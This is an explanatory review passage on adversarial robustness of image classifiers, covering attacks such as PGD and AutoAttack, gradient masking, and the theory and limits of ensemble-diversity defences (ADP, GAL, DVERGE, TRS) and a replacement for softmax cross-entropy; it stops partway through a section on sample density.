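# Ensemble diversity and softmax loss choices as defences against adversarial examples: evidence and limits

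## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual target is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A change too small for a person to notice can change its answer from "cat" to "dog". Researchers have proposed many defences, and attackers have broken most of them. Two of the less compute-intensive ideas were to train a group of networks to differ in their predictions and to replace the usual training loss. Judging either one requires some knowledge of how people attack classifiers and how to interpret the results.

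*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example for an input x as an altered input x′ that the model misclassifies and whose distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation limit. Most studies of image classifiers measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Real attackers need not keep to any such limit. Carlini and colleagues call the setting "highly limited", but defend it by arguing that a model that fails in it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

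A model's clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried.

Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients but can often submit inputs and read the answers. A transfer attack is a black-box attack that doesn't need those answers, because the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the target. This works because different networks often misclassify the same adversarial example, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial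 Examples*. Security engineers assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, so a defence should be judged by its white-box accuracy unless its designers explicitly claim to protect only against attackers who know less.

### From class scores to a loss

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

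Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Softmax cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, which here is −ln 0.844 = 0.17. Training changes the network's weights to lower this loss, while an attacker raises it by changing the picture and not the weights. If the altered picture has logits of 1.5, 2 and 0.2, the cat probability falls to 0.342, the loss rises to 1.07, and the classifier labels the picture a dog.

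### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find an adversarial image is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the main test of robustness.

1. Start from a random point inside the perturbation limit around the original image.
2. Compute the loss, usually cross-entropy, and its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
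3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and move each pixel value by a fixed step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: clip any pixel value that has left the permitted range back to its edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, each step is x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇ₓL)). The attacker can then restart from another random point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any restart ends in a misclassification. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a step size of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, with 7 steps during training and 20 for their hardest test. On their MNIST network, more steps and restarts reduced accuracy from 93.2% (40 steps from one starting point) to 89.3% (100 steps from each of 20 starting points).

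### Other generic attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of the full size ε. It is quick but weak. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

Other attacks change the loss. The margin loss from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, is computed directly from the logits. Its untargeted form is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, so any value above zero means a misclassification. For the cat photograph, the attack raises it from −2 to 0.5. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for their own attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and cross-entropy did worst. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most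 reliable on average but worse than cross-entropy on some models, and that switching between the two within one run beat either alone.

A multi-targeted attack runs PGD once towards each wrong class and succeeds if any run does. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain the advantage with a toy classifier that has one input and three classes. Within the perturbation limit, only one wrong class can overtake the true class, and only at the left-hand end of the range. PGD on the margin loss moves towards whichever wrong class scores higher locally, so from half of all starting points it goes right and gets stuck. Two random restarts therefore succeed 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²), while one run per wrong class always succeeds. This guarantee covers only linear models. The approach matters most for good classifiers, where few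 wrong classes are within reach and an ordinary run can easily move towards one that is not.

Gradient-free attacks use a model's outputs rather than its derivatives. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs only the class scores. It begins with vertical stripes of +ε and −ε across the image, then repeatedly recolours a randomly placed square and keeps the change if it shrinks the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label but need many more queries.

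### AutoAttack

With this many options, a defence's developers could choose a poor attack without meaning to. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore fixed a suite of four, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning:

- **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy**, 100 steps. Auto-PGD starts with a large step size and halves it at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled. It then resumes from the best point so far.
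- **Auto-PGD on a targeted "difference of logits ratio" loss**, run towards nine wrong classes. This loss is a margin divided by another difference between logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves it unchanged.
- **FAB**, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also run towards nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack**, with 5,000 queries.

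An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Results for three of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested show why they wanted a variety of attacks. The first network, from Mądry's group, was trained adversarially (a method described below). The second is from Atzmon and colleagues (2019). The third, from Xiao and colleagues (2020), uses "k-winners-take-all" layers, which set all but their k largest outputs to zero. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly at a limit of about 0.031.

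| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logits ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The second network would have seemed almost immune if tested with only the cross-entropy attack. FAB found no adversarial examples for the third network.

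AutoAttack is still the common benchmark. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared it with a larger pool of attacks on 30 robust models. When the attacks were limited in how much they could change each pixel, AutoAttack scored above 98% on every model by their index, where 100% means matching the best result of the whole pool. Nearly all the models were adversarially trained, so this is good evidence that AutoAttack is reliable for such models, but much weaker evidence for a defence with an unusual design.

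### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that image, but an attack can fail either because the model is robust or because the search missed an adversarial example. Robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and better attacks can only lower it. Establishing a lower bound requires a mathematical proof, known as certified robustness, that no perturbation within the limit changes the prediction.

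Published robust accuracy usually falls under stronger attacks, by amounts that vary widely between models. For the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group released as a public challenge, the multi-targeted attack of Gowal and colleagues reduced accuracy to 44.03% and AutoAttack reduced it to 44.04%, about three percentage points below the previous figure. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 non-randomised models and found lower accuracy than published for all but one. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for 8.

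### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The most common reason for a large gap is gradient masking, in which the defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The cat photograph shows one way this happens. Multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change the predicted class for any picture, but it reduces the wrong-class probabilities to about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy is a sum of terms weighted by those probabilities and by one minus the true-class probability, so it becomes exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this in the Atzmon network, where almost every gradient entry was zero and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work far better.

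Defensive distillation, a retraining method, cut the success rate of the attacks available at the time from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attributed this drop to inflated logits. They shrank the logits and made two other minor changes to a standard attack, which then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

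Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list symptoms that a reader can look for in a published evaluation:

- Accuracy stays above zero however large the limit. At a limit of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into plain grey, so no classifier can honestly beat guessing.
- One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks, or plain random sampling, find adversarial examples that white-box attacks miss. The k-winners-take-all network fits this pattern: Square Attack left 20.44% accuracy, and the best white-box attack 32.34%.
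- A larger limit does not make the attack more successful.
- Accuracy is still falling as the attacker adds steps. This one points to an unfinished attack more than to masking, and the simple check is to double the number of steps and see whether the result moves.

A defence can pass all of these checks and still be worthless, so evaluations also need adaptive attacks. The attacker designs these for the particular defence, working out why standard attacks might fail on it and changing the loss or the search accordingly. Adaptive attacks are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known tools to circumvent thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks by their own developers. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This is compatible with Croce and Hein's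 automated test, AutoAttack, which they present as a minimum for any new defence. A low AutoAttack score is enough to reject a defence, but a defence that scores well may still not be robust.

### Adversarial training and two cheaper proposals

Adversarial training is the standard for judging every other defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and framed the task as a min-max problem, finding the weights that minimise the loss on the worst perturbation within the limit. In practice, for each batch of training images, they run PGD against the current network and then update the weights on the resulting adversarial examples instead of the originals. Years of stronger attacks have reduced the method's accuracy under attack by only a few points, while reducing that of other defences to zero. The method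 takes much more computation than ordinary training, because seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations to every weight update. It also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 95.2% to 87.3% for the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

Those two drawbacks make the alternatives appealing. In 2019, Tianyu Pang and colleagues proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, which trains several networks together and adds a loss term that encourages them to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes. An adversarial example that fools one network should then be less likely to fool the others. Pang and colleagues presented ADP as a method that needs little extra computation and preserves accuracy on clean inputs.

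The Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, which Pang and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces softmax cross-entropy and trains the network to map all inputs of a class close to one fixed point, the class centre. It was appealing because it adds almost no computation to training, and its developers reported no drop in accuracy on clean inputs.

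## Theory: why models that disagree should be harder to fool

An ensemble combines several networks, called members, usually by averaging their class probabilities or by letting them vote. People have long made the same argument for juries as for ensembles whose members disagree. Suppose an altered picture has a 0.3 chance of fooling each of three members, and the members fail independently. A majority vote is then wrong only if at least two of them fail, which has probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. With five members, the probability falls to 0.163.

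Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a general version. (A Rashomon set is a collection of different models with almost equal accuracy.) Their Theorem C.6 covers a vote among an odd number K of members, each of which fails on a perturbed input with probability at most p, where p is below one half. If the failures are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is at most

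(2√(p(1 − p)))ᴷ

For p = 0.3, the expression in the outer brackets is 0.917. The bound is loose for three members (0.77, while the exact value is 0.216), but it shrinks exponentially as members are added and is about 0.012 at 51 members.

Theorem C.7 replaces independence with a cap ρ on the correlation between any two members' failures. However many members join, the bound then stays above

p(1 − p)ρ / (p(1 − p)ρ + (½ − p)²)

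With p = 0.3 and a correlation of even 0.1, the bound is 0.34, which is no better than a single member's failure rate. The true failure rate may be lower, but the theorem no longer guarantees any gain. Both theorems also require p to be below one half. If three independent members each fail with probability 0.6, the majority fails more often, with probability 0.648.

Networks trained in the usual way on the same data share many weaknesses, so their failures correlate. Four training methods published between 2019 and 2021 try to reduce that correlation.

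### ADP: separating the wrong answers

Older ensemble methods trained members to make different errors, which suits weak classifiers. Modern networks make few errors on their training data, so training them to make different errors would mostly add new ones. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore define diversity only over the wrong classes.

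Take one training picture, K members and L classes. For each member, drop the true-class probability and scale the other L − 1 probabilities into a vector of length 1. Let these K vectors be the columns of a matrix M. Diversity is then

D = det(MᵀM)

which is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. D is 0 if two members divide their wrong-class probability in the same proportions. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the vectors are all at right angles, and since probabilities cannot be negative, this means that no two members give any probability to the same wrong class. For two members, D = 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

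Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training minimises

(sum of the members' cross-entropies) − α · H − β · ln D

H is the Shannon entropy of the averaged prediction, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. The constants α and β set the weight of each term.

Theorem 1 covers the case α = 0, in which only the volume term remains. The best solution is then for every member to give the true class probability 1, exactly as in ordinary training. The cat photograph from the previous section shows why. Suppose one member gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1, while another gives cat 0.9 and frog 0.1. Their wrong-class vectors are at right angles, so D = 1. If both raise cat to 0.9999 and shrink the rest to 0.0001, D is still 1, and each member's cross-entropy has fallen from 0.105 to 0.0001. Volume depends only on proportions, so it gives training no reason to keep the wrong-class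 probabilities at a meaningful size. (Strictly, the theorem describes a limit, because a vector of zeros has no direction.)

The entropy term supplies that reason. Under Theorem 2, with α above zero and β = 0, all members give the true class the same probability p, and the averaged prediction spreads the remainder evenly over the wrong classes. The value of p solves

1/p = (α/K) · ln( p(L − 1) / (1 − p) )

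The left side is the rate at which a member's cross-entropy falls as the member moves probability to the true class. The right side is the rate at which the entropy reward falls, and training settles where the two rates match. For three members, ten classes and α = 2, the solution is p ≈ 0.588, which makes both sides about 1.70. Each wrong class then gets a probability of 0.412/9 ≈ 0.046 in the ensemble's average prediction.

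Theorem 2 fixes only the average over members, so each member can still divide its own 0.412 in many ways. Corollary 1 adds the volume term back (β above zero) and assumes that K divides L − 1. At the optimum the members split the wrong classes into K equal groups, one group each. In the example, each member puts 0.412/3 = 0.137 on each of its own three wrong classes and nothing on the other six:

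| | True class | Wrong classes 1–3 | Wrong classes 4–6 | Wrong classes 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.588 | 0.137 each | 0 | 0 |
| Member B | 0.588 | 0 | 0.137 each | 0 |
| Member C | 0.588 | 0 | 0 | 0.137 each |
| Average | 0.588 | 0.046 each | 0.046 each | 0.046 each |

The method is called "adaptive" because the split can differ from one picture to the next, even within a class. Pang and colleagues also considered a more familiar measure of disagreement, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members' whole predictions. They rejected it because the resulting problem has no solution with every probability strictly between 0 and 1, and because the divergence can outweigh cross-entropy and favour a wrong prediction.

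These results assume that a network can output any set of probabilities for each picture. They describe the predictions that training is meant to produce, and they don't model an attacker. The link to robustness is an informal argument that an adversarial example must make a network predict some wrong class, so ensemble members that rank the wrong classes differently should be less likely to predict the same one.

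### GAL: separating the gradients

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) consider each model's adversarial subspace, the set of perturbation directions that make it fail. A perturbation that fools several members must lie where their subspaces overlap. Existing ways of measuring these subspaces required too much computation to use in training or had no usable derivative, so Kariyappa and Qureshi use the members' input gradients as a proxy. If two gradients point the same way, a change that raises one member's loss will probably raise the other's too.

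For members a and b with loss gradients gₐ and g_b, the cosine similarity is

cos(gₐ, g_b) = gₐ · g_b / (‖gₐ‖ ‖g_b‖)

The natural measure for a whole ensemble is the largest cosine over all pairs, but a maximum is awkward to minimise by gradient descent. The gradient alignment loss (GAL) is a smooth substitute:

GAL = ln Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)), summed over all pairs

Training minimises the members' average cross-entropy plus λ · GAL, where λ is a weight. With three members, GAL is 2.10 if all the gradients point the same way and 1.10 if they are at right angles. Its minimum is 0.60, when the gradients are 120° apart in a plane. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) used a closely related loss for three-network ensembles, first minimising the largest cosine and then maximising the sum of the pairwise angles.

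Kariyappa and Qureshi designed GAL against transfer attacks, and their theory makes no promise about a white-box attacker.

### DVERGE: separating the weaknesses

A third proposal came from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, who argued that neither wrong-class probabilities nor gradient angles match the weaknesses that members actually share. They start from an earlier conjecture that networks rely partly on "non-robust features". These are patterns that help to predict the label but mean nothing to a person, and small perturbations can change them. Networks trained on the same data tend to pick up the same ones. DVERGE extracts each member's non-robust features and trains the other members not to depend on them:

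1. Pick a training picture x, say of a cat, and an unrelated source picture s, say of a ship.
2. Within the perturbation limit around the ship, use PGD to find the picture z that brings member j's hidden-layer values as close as possible to its values for the cat. In symbols, minimise ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖² over all z with ‖z − s‖∞ ≤ ε.
3. The result still looks like a ship, but member j tends to call it a cat.
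4. Train every other member to label it a ship.
5. Repeat with each member in the role of j.

The underlying measure of diversity is how badly each member recognises the "cat" in pictures made from the other member's features. This measure has no upper limit, so training to maximise it could diverge. Step 4 avoids this by giving each member an ordinary classification task with a correct answer.

Adversarial training uses examples made against the network itself, which forces the network to give up its non-robust features. A DVERGE member is trained on examples made against the other members, so it can keep non-robust features that the others lack. Yang and colleagues expect this to preserve more clean accuracy than adversarial training does. They also say that DVERGE takes nearly as much computation to train, which removes most of the computational advantage that made diversity attractive.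 Like GAL, DVERGE is designed to defend against transfer attacks.

### TRS: bounds on transfer

*TRS* (2021) gave the first formal bounds on how often an adversarial example transfers between two models, and used them to argue that separating the models' gradients is not enough to prevent transfer. A gradient describes a model only at one point. Two classifiers can have decision boundaries that nearly coincide but are folded into fine steps, so that their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. A perturbation that crosses one boundary also crosses the other.

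Smoothness rules this out by limiting how sharply a boundary can fold. A model is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, so a smaller β means a smoother model. Theorem 2 in *TRS* concerns two β-smooth models F and G and an attacker who wants both to output a chosen wrong label. The attacker's perturbation has Euclidean length at most ε. The probability that one perturbation succeeds on both models is at most

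(ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on clean inputs, B is a cap on the length of their gradients, and S is the largest cosine between the two gradients at any input. ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's label on a clean input.

Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that each ξ is 0.1, ℓ_min is 4, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.2. The bound is 0.111 when the gradients are fully aligned (S = 1) and 0.096 when they are at right angles (S = 0). Keeping the gradients aligned but halving their length lowers the bound from 0.111 to 0.071. The bound therefore suggests that short gradients matter more than diverse ones, and a single network can have short gradients.

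The bound is also hard to apply to real networks. S is a maximum over all inputs, so a single image with aligned gradients brings it close to 1. Training lowers the cosine only at the training images. As defined, ℓ_min also covers images that belong to the attacker's chosen class, where the loss is near zero and the denominator would be negative.

Theorem 1 gives a lower bound. For an attack that always succeeds on F, the probability of transfer to G is at least

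1 − (η_F + η_G) − (ε + c_F)/(ε + c_G) − (ε/(ε + c_G)) · √(2 − 2S′)

where η_F and η_G are clean error rates and S′ is the smallest cosine between the gradients. The constants c_F and c_G depend on each model's losses and gradient lengths, with c_F a maximum over inputs and c_G the corresponding minimum. *TRS* reads this as showing that aligned gradients force transfer. The formula does rise with S′, but it can be empty. If F and G are the same model, every successful attack transfers. Yet c_F is then at least as large as c_G, so for a positive denominator the first ratio is at least 1 and the bound is never above zero.

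The training method, Transferability Reduced Smooth (TRS), adds this term for every pair of members:

λₐ · |cos(g_F, g_G)| + λ_b · max (‖g_F‖ + ‖g_G‖)

The maximum is taken over all pictures within a small distance of the training picture, and training uses PGD to find the worst one. Gradient length stands in for β, which is difficult to control directly. Taking the absolute value of the cosine makes right angles the ideal in TRS, whereas GAL's ideal for two members is a cosine of −1. TRS avoids opposite gradients because members that have them contradict each other rather than merely differ. In the *TRS* experiments, a version with only the cosine term fell to 0.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, which fits the claim that controlling gradient angles is not enough.

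### An attacker who aims at every member

Most of this reasoning assumes an attacker who targets one member and hopes the perturbation also fools the others. Gradient diversity helps against such an attacker. Hsu and colleagues show the exact effect for linear models. A perturbation of length η aimed at one model reduces a second model's margin by η times the length of the second model's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. If the vectors are at right angles, the second model is unaffected.

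A white-box attacker has every member's gradient and can combine them. Suppose M members have loss gradients g₁ to g_M, each of length G and at right angles to the others. To first order, a perturbation δ raises member i's loss by gᵢ · δ, so a step of length ε along one member's gradient raises that member's loss by εG and leaves the others' losses unchanged. The attacker can instead step along the sum of the gradients.

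1. Because the gradients are at right angles, the sum has length G√M.
2. A step of length ε along the sum is δ = ε(g₁ + … + g_M)/(G√M).
3. In gᵢ · δ, every product except gᵢ · gᵢ = G² vanishes, which leaves εG²/(G√M) = εG/√M.

Every member's loss therefore rises at once, at 1/√M of the single-model rate. The rate is 71% for two members, 58% for three, 45% for five and 35% for eight, and cutting it to 10% would take 100. No other direction raises the loss of its least-affected member faster, so gradients at right angles provide no more protection than this. Against three members, the attacker can compensate with a perturbation 1.73 times as large. If each member alone fails at 2/255, the three together should fail at about 3.5/255, well within the usual limit of 8/255.

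The upper bound in *TRS* contains the same figure. The bound includes the term √((1 + S)/2), which is the cosine of half the angle between the two gradients and measures how well one step can follow both. When the gradients are at right angles, this term is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

That calculation assumes a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. With the more common limit on each pixel, the result depends on which pixels the gradients cover. If the gradients are spread over all pixels in unrelated random patterns, the rate is again about 1/√M. If each member responds to a different part of the picture, the gradients are also at right angles, but the attacker can change every part by the full ε and so loses nothing by attacking all members at once.

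Other details also favour the attacker:

- **A majority is enough.** Against a vote of three members at right angles, a step along two of the gradients raises both losses at 71% of the single-model rate. Even in GAL's ideal case, with three gradients 120° apart, a step along two of them raises both losses at 50%. The third member becomes more confident in the right answer, but it loses the vote.
- **Gradients rarely have equal lengths.** *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) points out that a white-box attacker can go for the members with the largest gradients, and it proposes controlling gradient length as well as angle.
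- **Averaging can let one member decide.** At ADP's theoretical optimum with three members, each gives cat only 0.588. If an attacker drives one member to put everything on dog, and dog is among another member's three wrong classes, the average becomes 0.392 for cat and 0.379 for dog. A slight push on the remaining members then changes the answer.

In GAL's ideal case for three models, the gradients point 120° apart. If they are also equal in size, they sum to zero, and the summed loss therefore has no gradient at that point. This is a form of gradient masking, so a failed PGD attack on such an ensemble would be weak evidence of robustness.

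This undermines the jury argument. Theorem C.6 is valid, but its p and its independence assumption both depend on how the perturbation is chosen. An attacker who optimises against the whole ensemble searches for perturbations that make the members fail together. Even without such a search, independence is doubtful, because some images lie close to every member's decision boundary. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a 2026 paper on combined defences, makes the general point that an attacker can look for whatever the members share.

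Hsu and colleagues do not claim that any measure of diversity guarantees robustness against adaptive attacks, and they acknowledge that an attacker could target several models at once. But they argue that such attacks require a lot of computation and that a perturbation that fools many diverse models may not exist. Both arguments have some merit for the sparse decision trees used in most of their experiments, where attacks have to search through combinations of features. The arguments are weaker for neural networks, because differentiating the averaged output automatically combines all the members' gradients, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of members.

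Diversity can also help attackers. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, study attackers who build adversarial examples on several substitute models before trying them on an unknown target. They split the error of such an attack into parts that include the diversity of the substitutes, and recommend using more numerous and varied substitutes.

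### Clean inputs and their neighbours

Another problem with ADP is that it measures diversity only at the training picture, while an attacker can choose any picture within ε of it.

Suppose the three members in the table above differ only in the constants added to their logits, so that any change to the pixels shifts the logits of all three in the same way. The constants alone can produce the ideal pattern of probabilities, with D arbitrarily close to 1. ADP's loss at that picture would then be at its minimum, even though the members share every direction of weakness.

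The different starting points have some effect. If a member gives cat 0.588 and dog 0.137, the dog logit must gain 1.46 on the cat logit before the prediction changes to dog. If the member gave dog only 0.001, the required gain would be 6.38. But ADP also moves each member closer to its own three wrong classes, because the gap would be 2.55 if the remaining probability were spread evenly over all nine. The size of the pixel change needed to produce any of these shifts depends on the slopes of the logits, which do not appear in the loss.

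Training for different wrong answers might change the slopes indirectly. In plots by Pang and colleagues, hidden features are arranged differently across ADP members but similarly across ordinary members. That is a reason to run attacks on ADP ensembles, but the theorems don't predict the outcome. DVERGE and TRS both take the neighbourhood into account during training, which requires extra PGD steps.

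### Theory from 2023 to 2025

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, later asked whether an ensemble of two networks is provably a better defence than a single network. They studied "ambiguous pairs", which are two examples from the data set that are close together but belong to different classes. Robust training flattens the loss around each example, which makes such pairs harder to separate.

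Their Theorem 4.1 states that two networks, combined by averaging or by taking the larger probability for each class, have a lower expected error rate on ambiguous pairs than one network of the same kind. It assumes fully connected networks with bounded loss curvature and bounded weights. It also assumes that, with probability at least 42.5%, each network recognises one example in a pair with a score clearly above one half and makes only a mild error on the other. The 42.5% comes from solving a polynomial inequality in the proof.

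The theorem is a real result about ensembles, but it gives little support for diversity as a defence. Its error rate is an average over pairs in the data set, with no search for the worst perturbation. It compares two networks with a single network the same size as each of them, so it doesn't rule out that a single larger network would do as well. Its conditions include no diversity term. Deng and Mu note that it covers only two networks and list larger ensembles as future work.

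*On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines diversity as the average of the members' worst-case losses minus the ensemble's worst-case loss, where each worst case is taken over all perturbations within the limit. Computing this exactly is NP-hard, even for two networks, so any practical training loss has to approximate it.

Guo and colleagues then derive what a first-order approximation implies. For squared loss, with members fⱼ, their average f, and correct output y, the ensemble's worst-case loss equals the average of the members' worst-case losses minus three quantities:

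- **Prediction diversity:** the average of (fⱼ − f)², the ordinary spread of the outputs.
- **Gradient diversity:** ε² times the gap between the members' average squared gradient length and the squared length of the ensemble's gradient.
- **Cross diversity:** 2ε times the gap between the members' average of (error × gradient length) and the same product for the ensemble.

Prediction diversity matters most when the perturbation limit ε is small, and the gradient terms come to matter more as ε grows. If the M members have gradients of equal length G at right angles to each other, the gradient of their averaged output has length G/√M, so the decomposition agrees with the calculation above.

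GAL and related methods use only the angle between members' gradients, which cannot by itself determine how robust an ensemble is. In one example from Guo and colleagues, two ensembles of two linear models have the same angle between their gradients, about 117°, and the same average worst-case loss for their members, 24. The first ensemble's gradients have lengths of 1.41 and 3.16, while both of the second's have length 2.34. The worst-case loss is 8 for the first ensemble and about 7.2 for the second. In their experiments on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, adding members kept reducing the ensemble's adversarial loss while the average cosine between gradients hardly changed.

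In this decomposition, more diversity lowers the ensemble's loss only if the members' own worst-case losses stay the same. Longer gradients pointing in different directions, for example, increase gradient diversity but also make every member easier to attack. The decomposition also assumes that each network is linear within the perturbation limit, an approximation that *TRS* warned about.

Guo and colleagues also note that ADP's right angles apply only to clean examples. Their method keeps ADP's entropy and volume terms but computes them from the members' predictions on adversarial examples. This extends the diversity from a picture to its neighbours, at least for the perturbations used in training. It also requires generating an adversarial example for every member, which ADP had avoided.

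## Theory: what was said to be wrong with softmax cross-entropy

The other defence that needs little extra computation keeps a single network and changes its training loss. Pang, Xu and colleagues made the case for it in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019, presented at a conference in 2020). They start from the premise that learning a robust classifier takes more training data than learning an accurate one. They argue that softmax cross-entropy uses that data poorly because it lets a network spread the training images thinly across its feature space. A loss that packs each class tightly around one point should give the network enough examples in each neighbourhood to learn robustly.

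A picture's feature vector, z, is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer. A final linear layer turns z into logits, h = Wz + b.

### How much data robustness needs

The premise about data rests on *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which analyses an artificial problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each "picture" has d pixel values and equals its label times a fixed pattern, plus random noise. The pattern's values are about 1 in size, while the noise in each pixel can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

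One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier that almost always has an error rate of 1% or less. If an attacker may change each pixel by ε, the same error rate takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d (for all but very small ε). With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / ln d, no learning algorithm does appreciably better than guessing. The factor √d comes from the way noise adds up:

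1. Multiply each of n examples by its label and average them. Use the result as the classifier's weights. Each weight is the pattern's value plus noise of size s/√n, where s is the noise in one pixel.
2. On a clean picture, most of the noise cancels in the sum over d pixels, which leaves a score of about d for the right class.
3. An attacker moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction hurts, so the score drops by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Nothing cancels in that sum, which is roughly d·s/√n when noise dominates the weights.
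4. The right class therefore survives only if ε·s/√n is below about 1, so n must exceed about ε²s². At the highest noise level, s² is proportional to √d.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so √d is about 55. Real photographs don't follow this model, but Schmidt and colleagues also reported a suggestive result on real ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier fitted the training pictures almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test pictures was only 47%.

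The size of the gap depends on the data, as the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also stresses. In a second model, where every pixel is either +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues showed that rounding each pixel to the nearer value removes the need for extra examples. They suggest this is why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

The lower bound in the Gaussian model applies to every learning algorithm, so no choice of loss can make up for too little data in that model. Pang and colleagues use the result more loosely. They reason that the images are fixed, but training determines where each one lies in feature space, and so how many others lie near it.

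### Sample density under softmax

They define the sample density near a feature vector z as

SD(z) = ΔN / Vol(ΔB)

where ΔB is a small region containing z, Vol is its volume and ΔN is the number of training pictures whose features fall inside it. For ΔB they take the thin shell of points whose loss lies between C and C + ΔC, on the assumption that density is roughly constant along a surface of equal loss.

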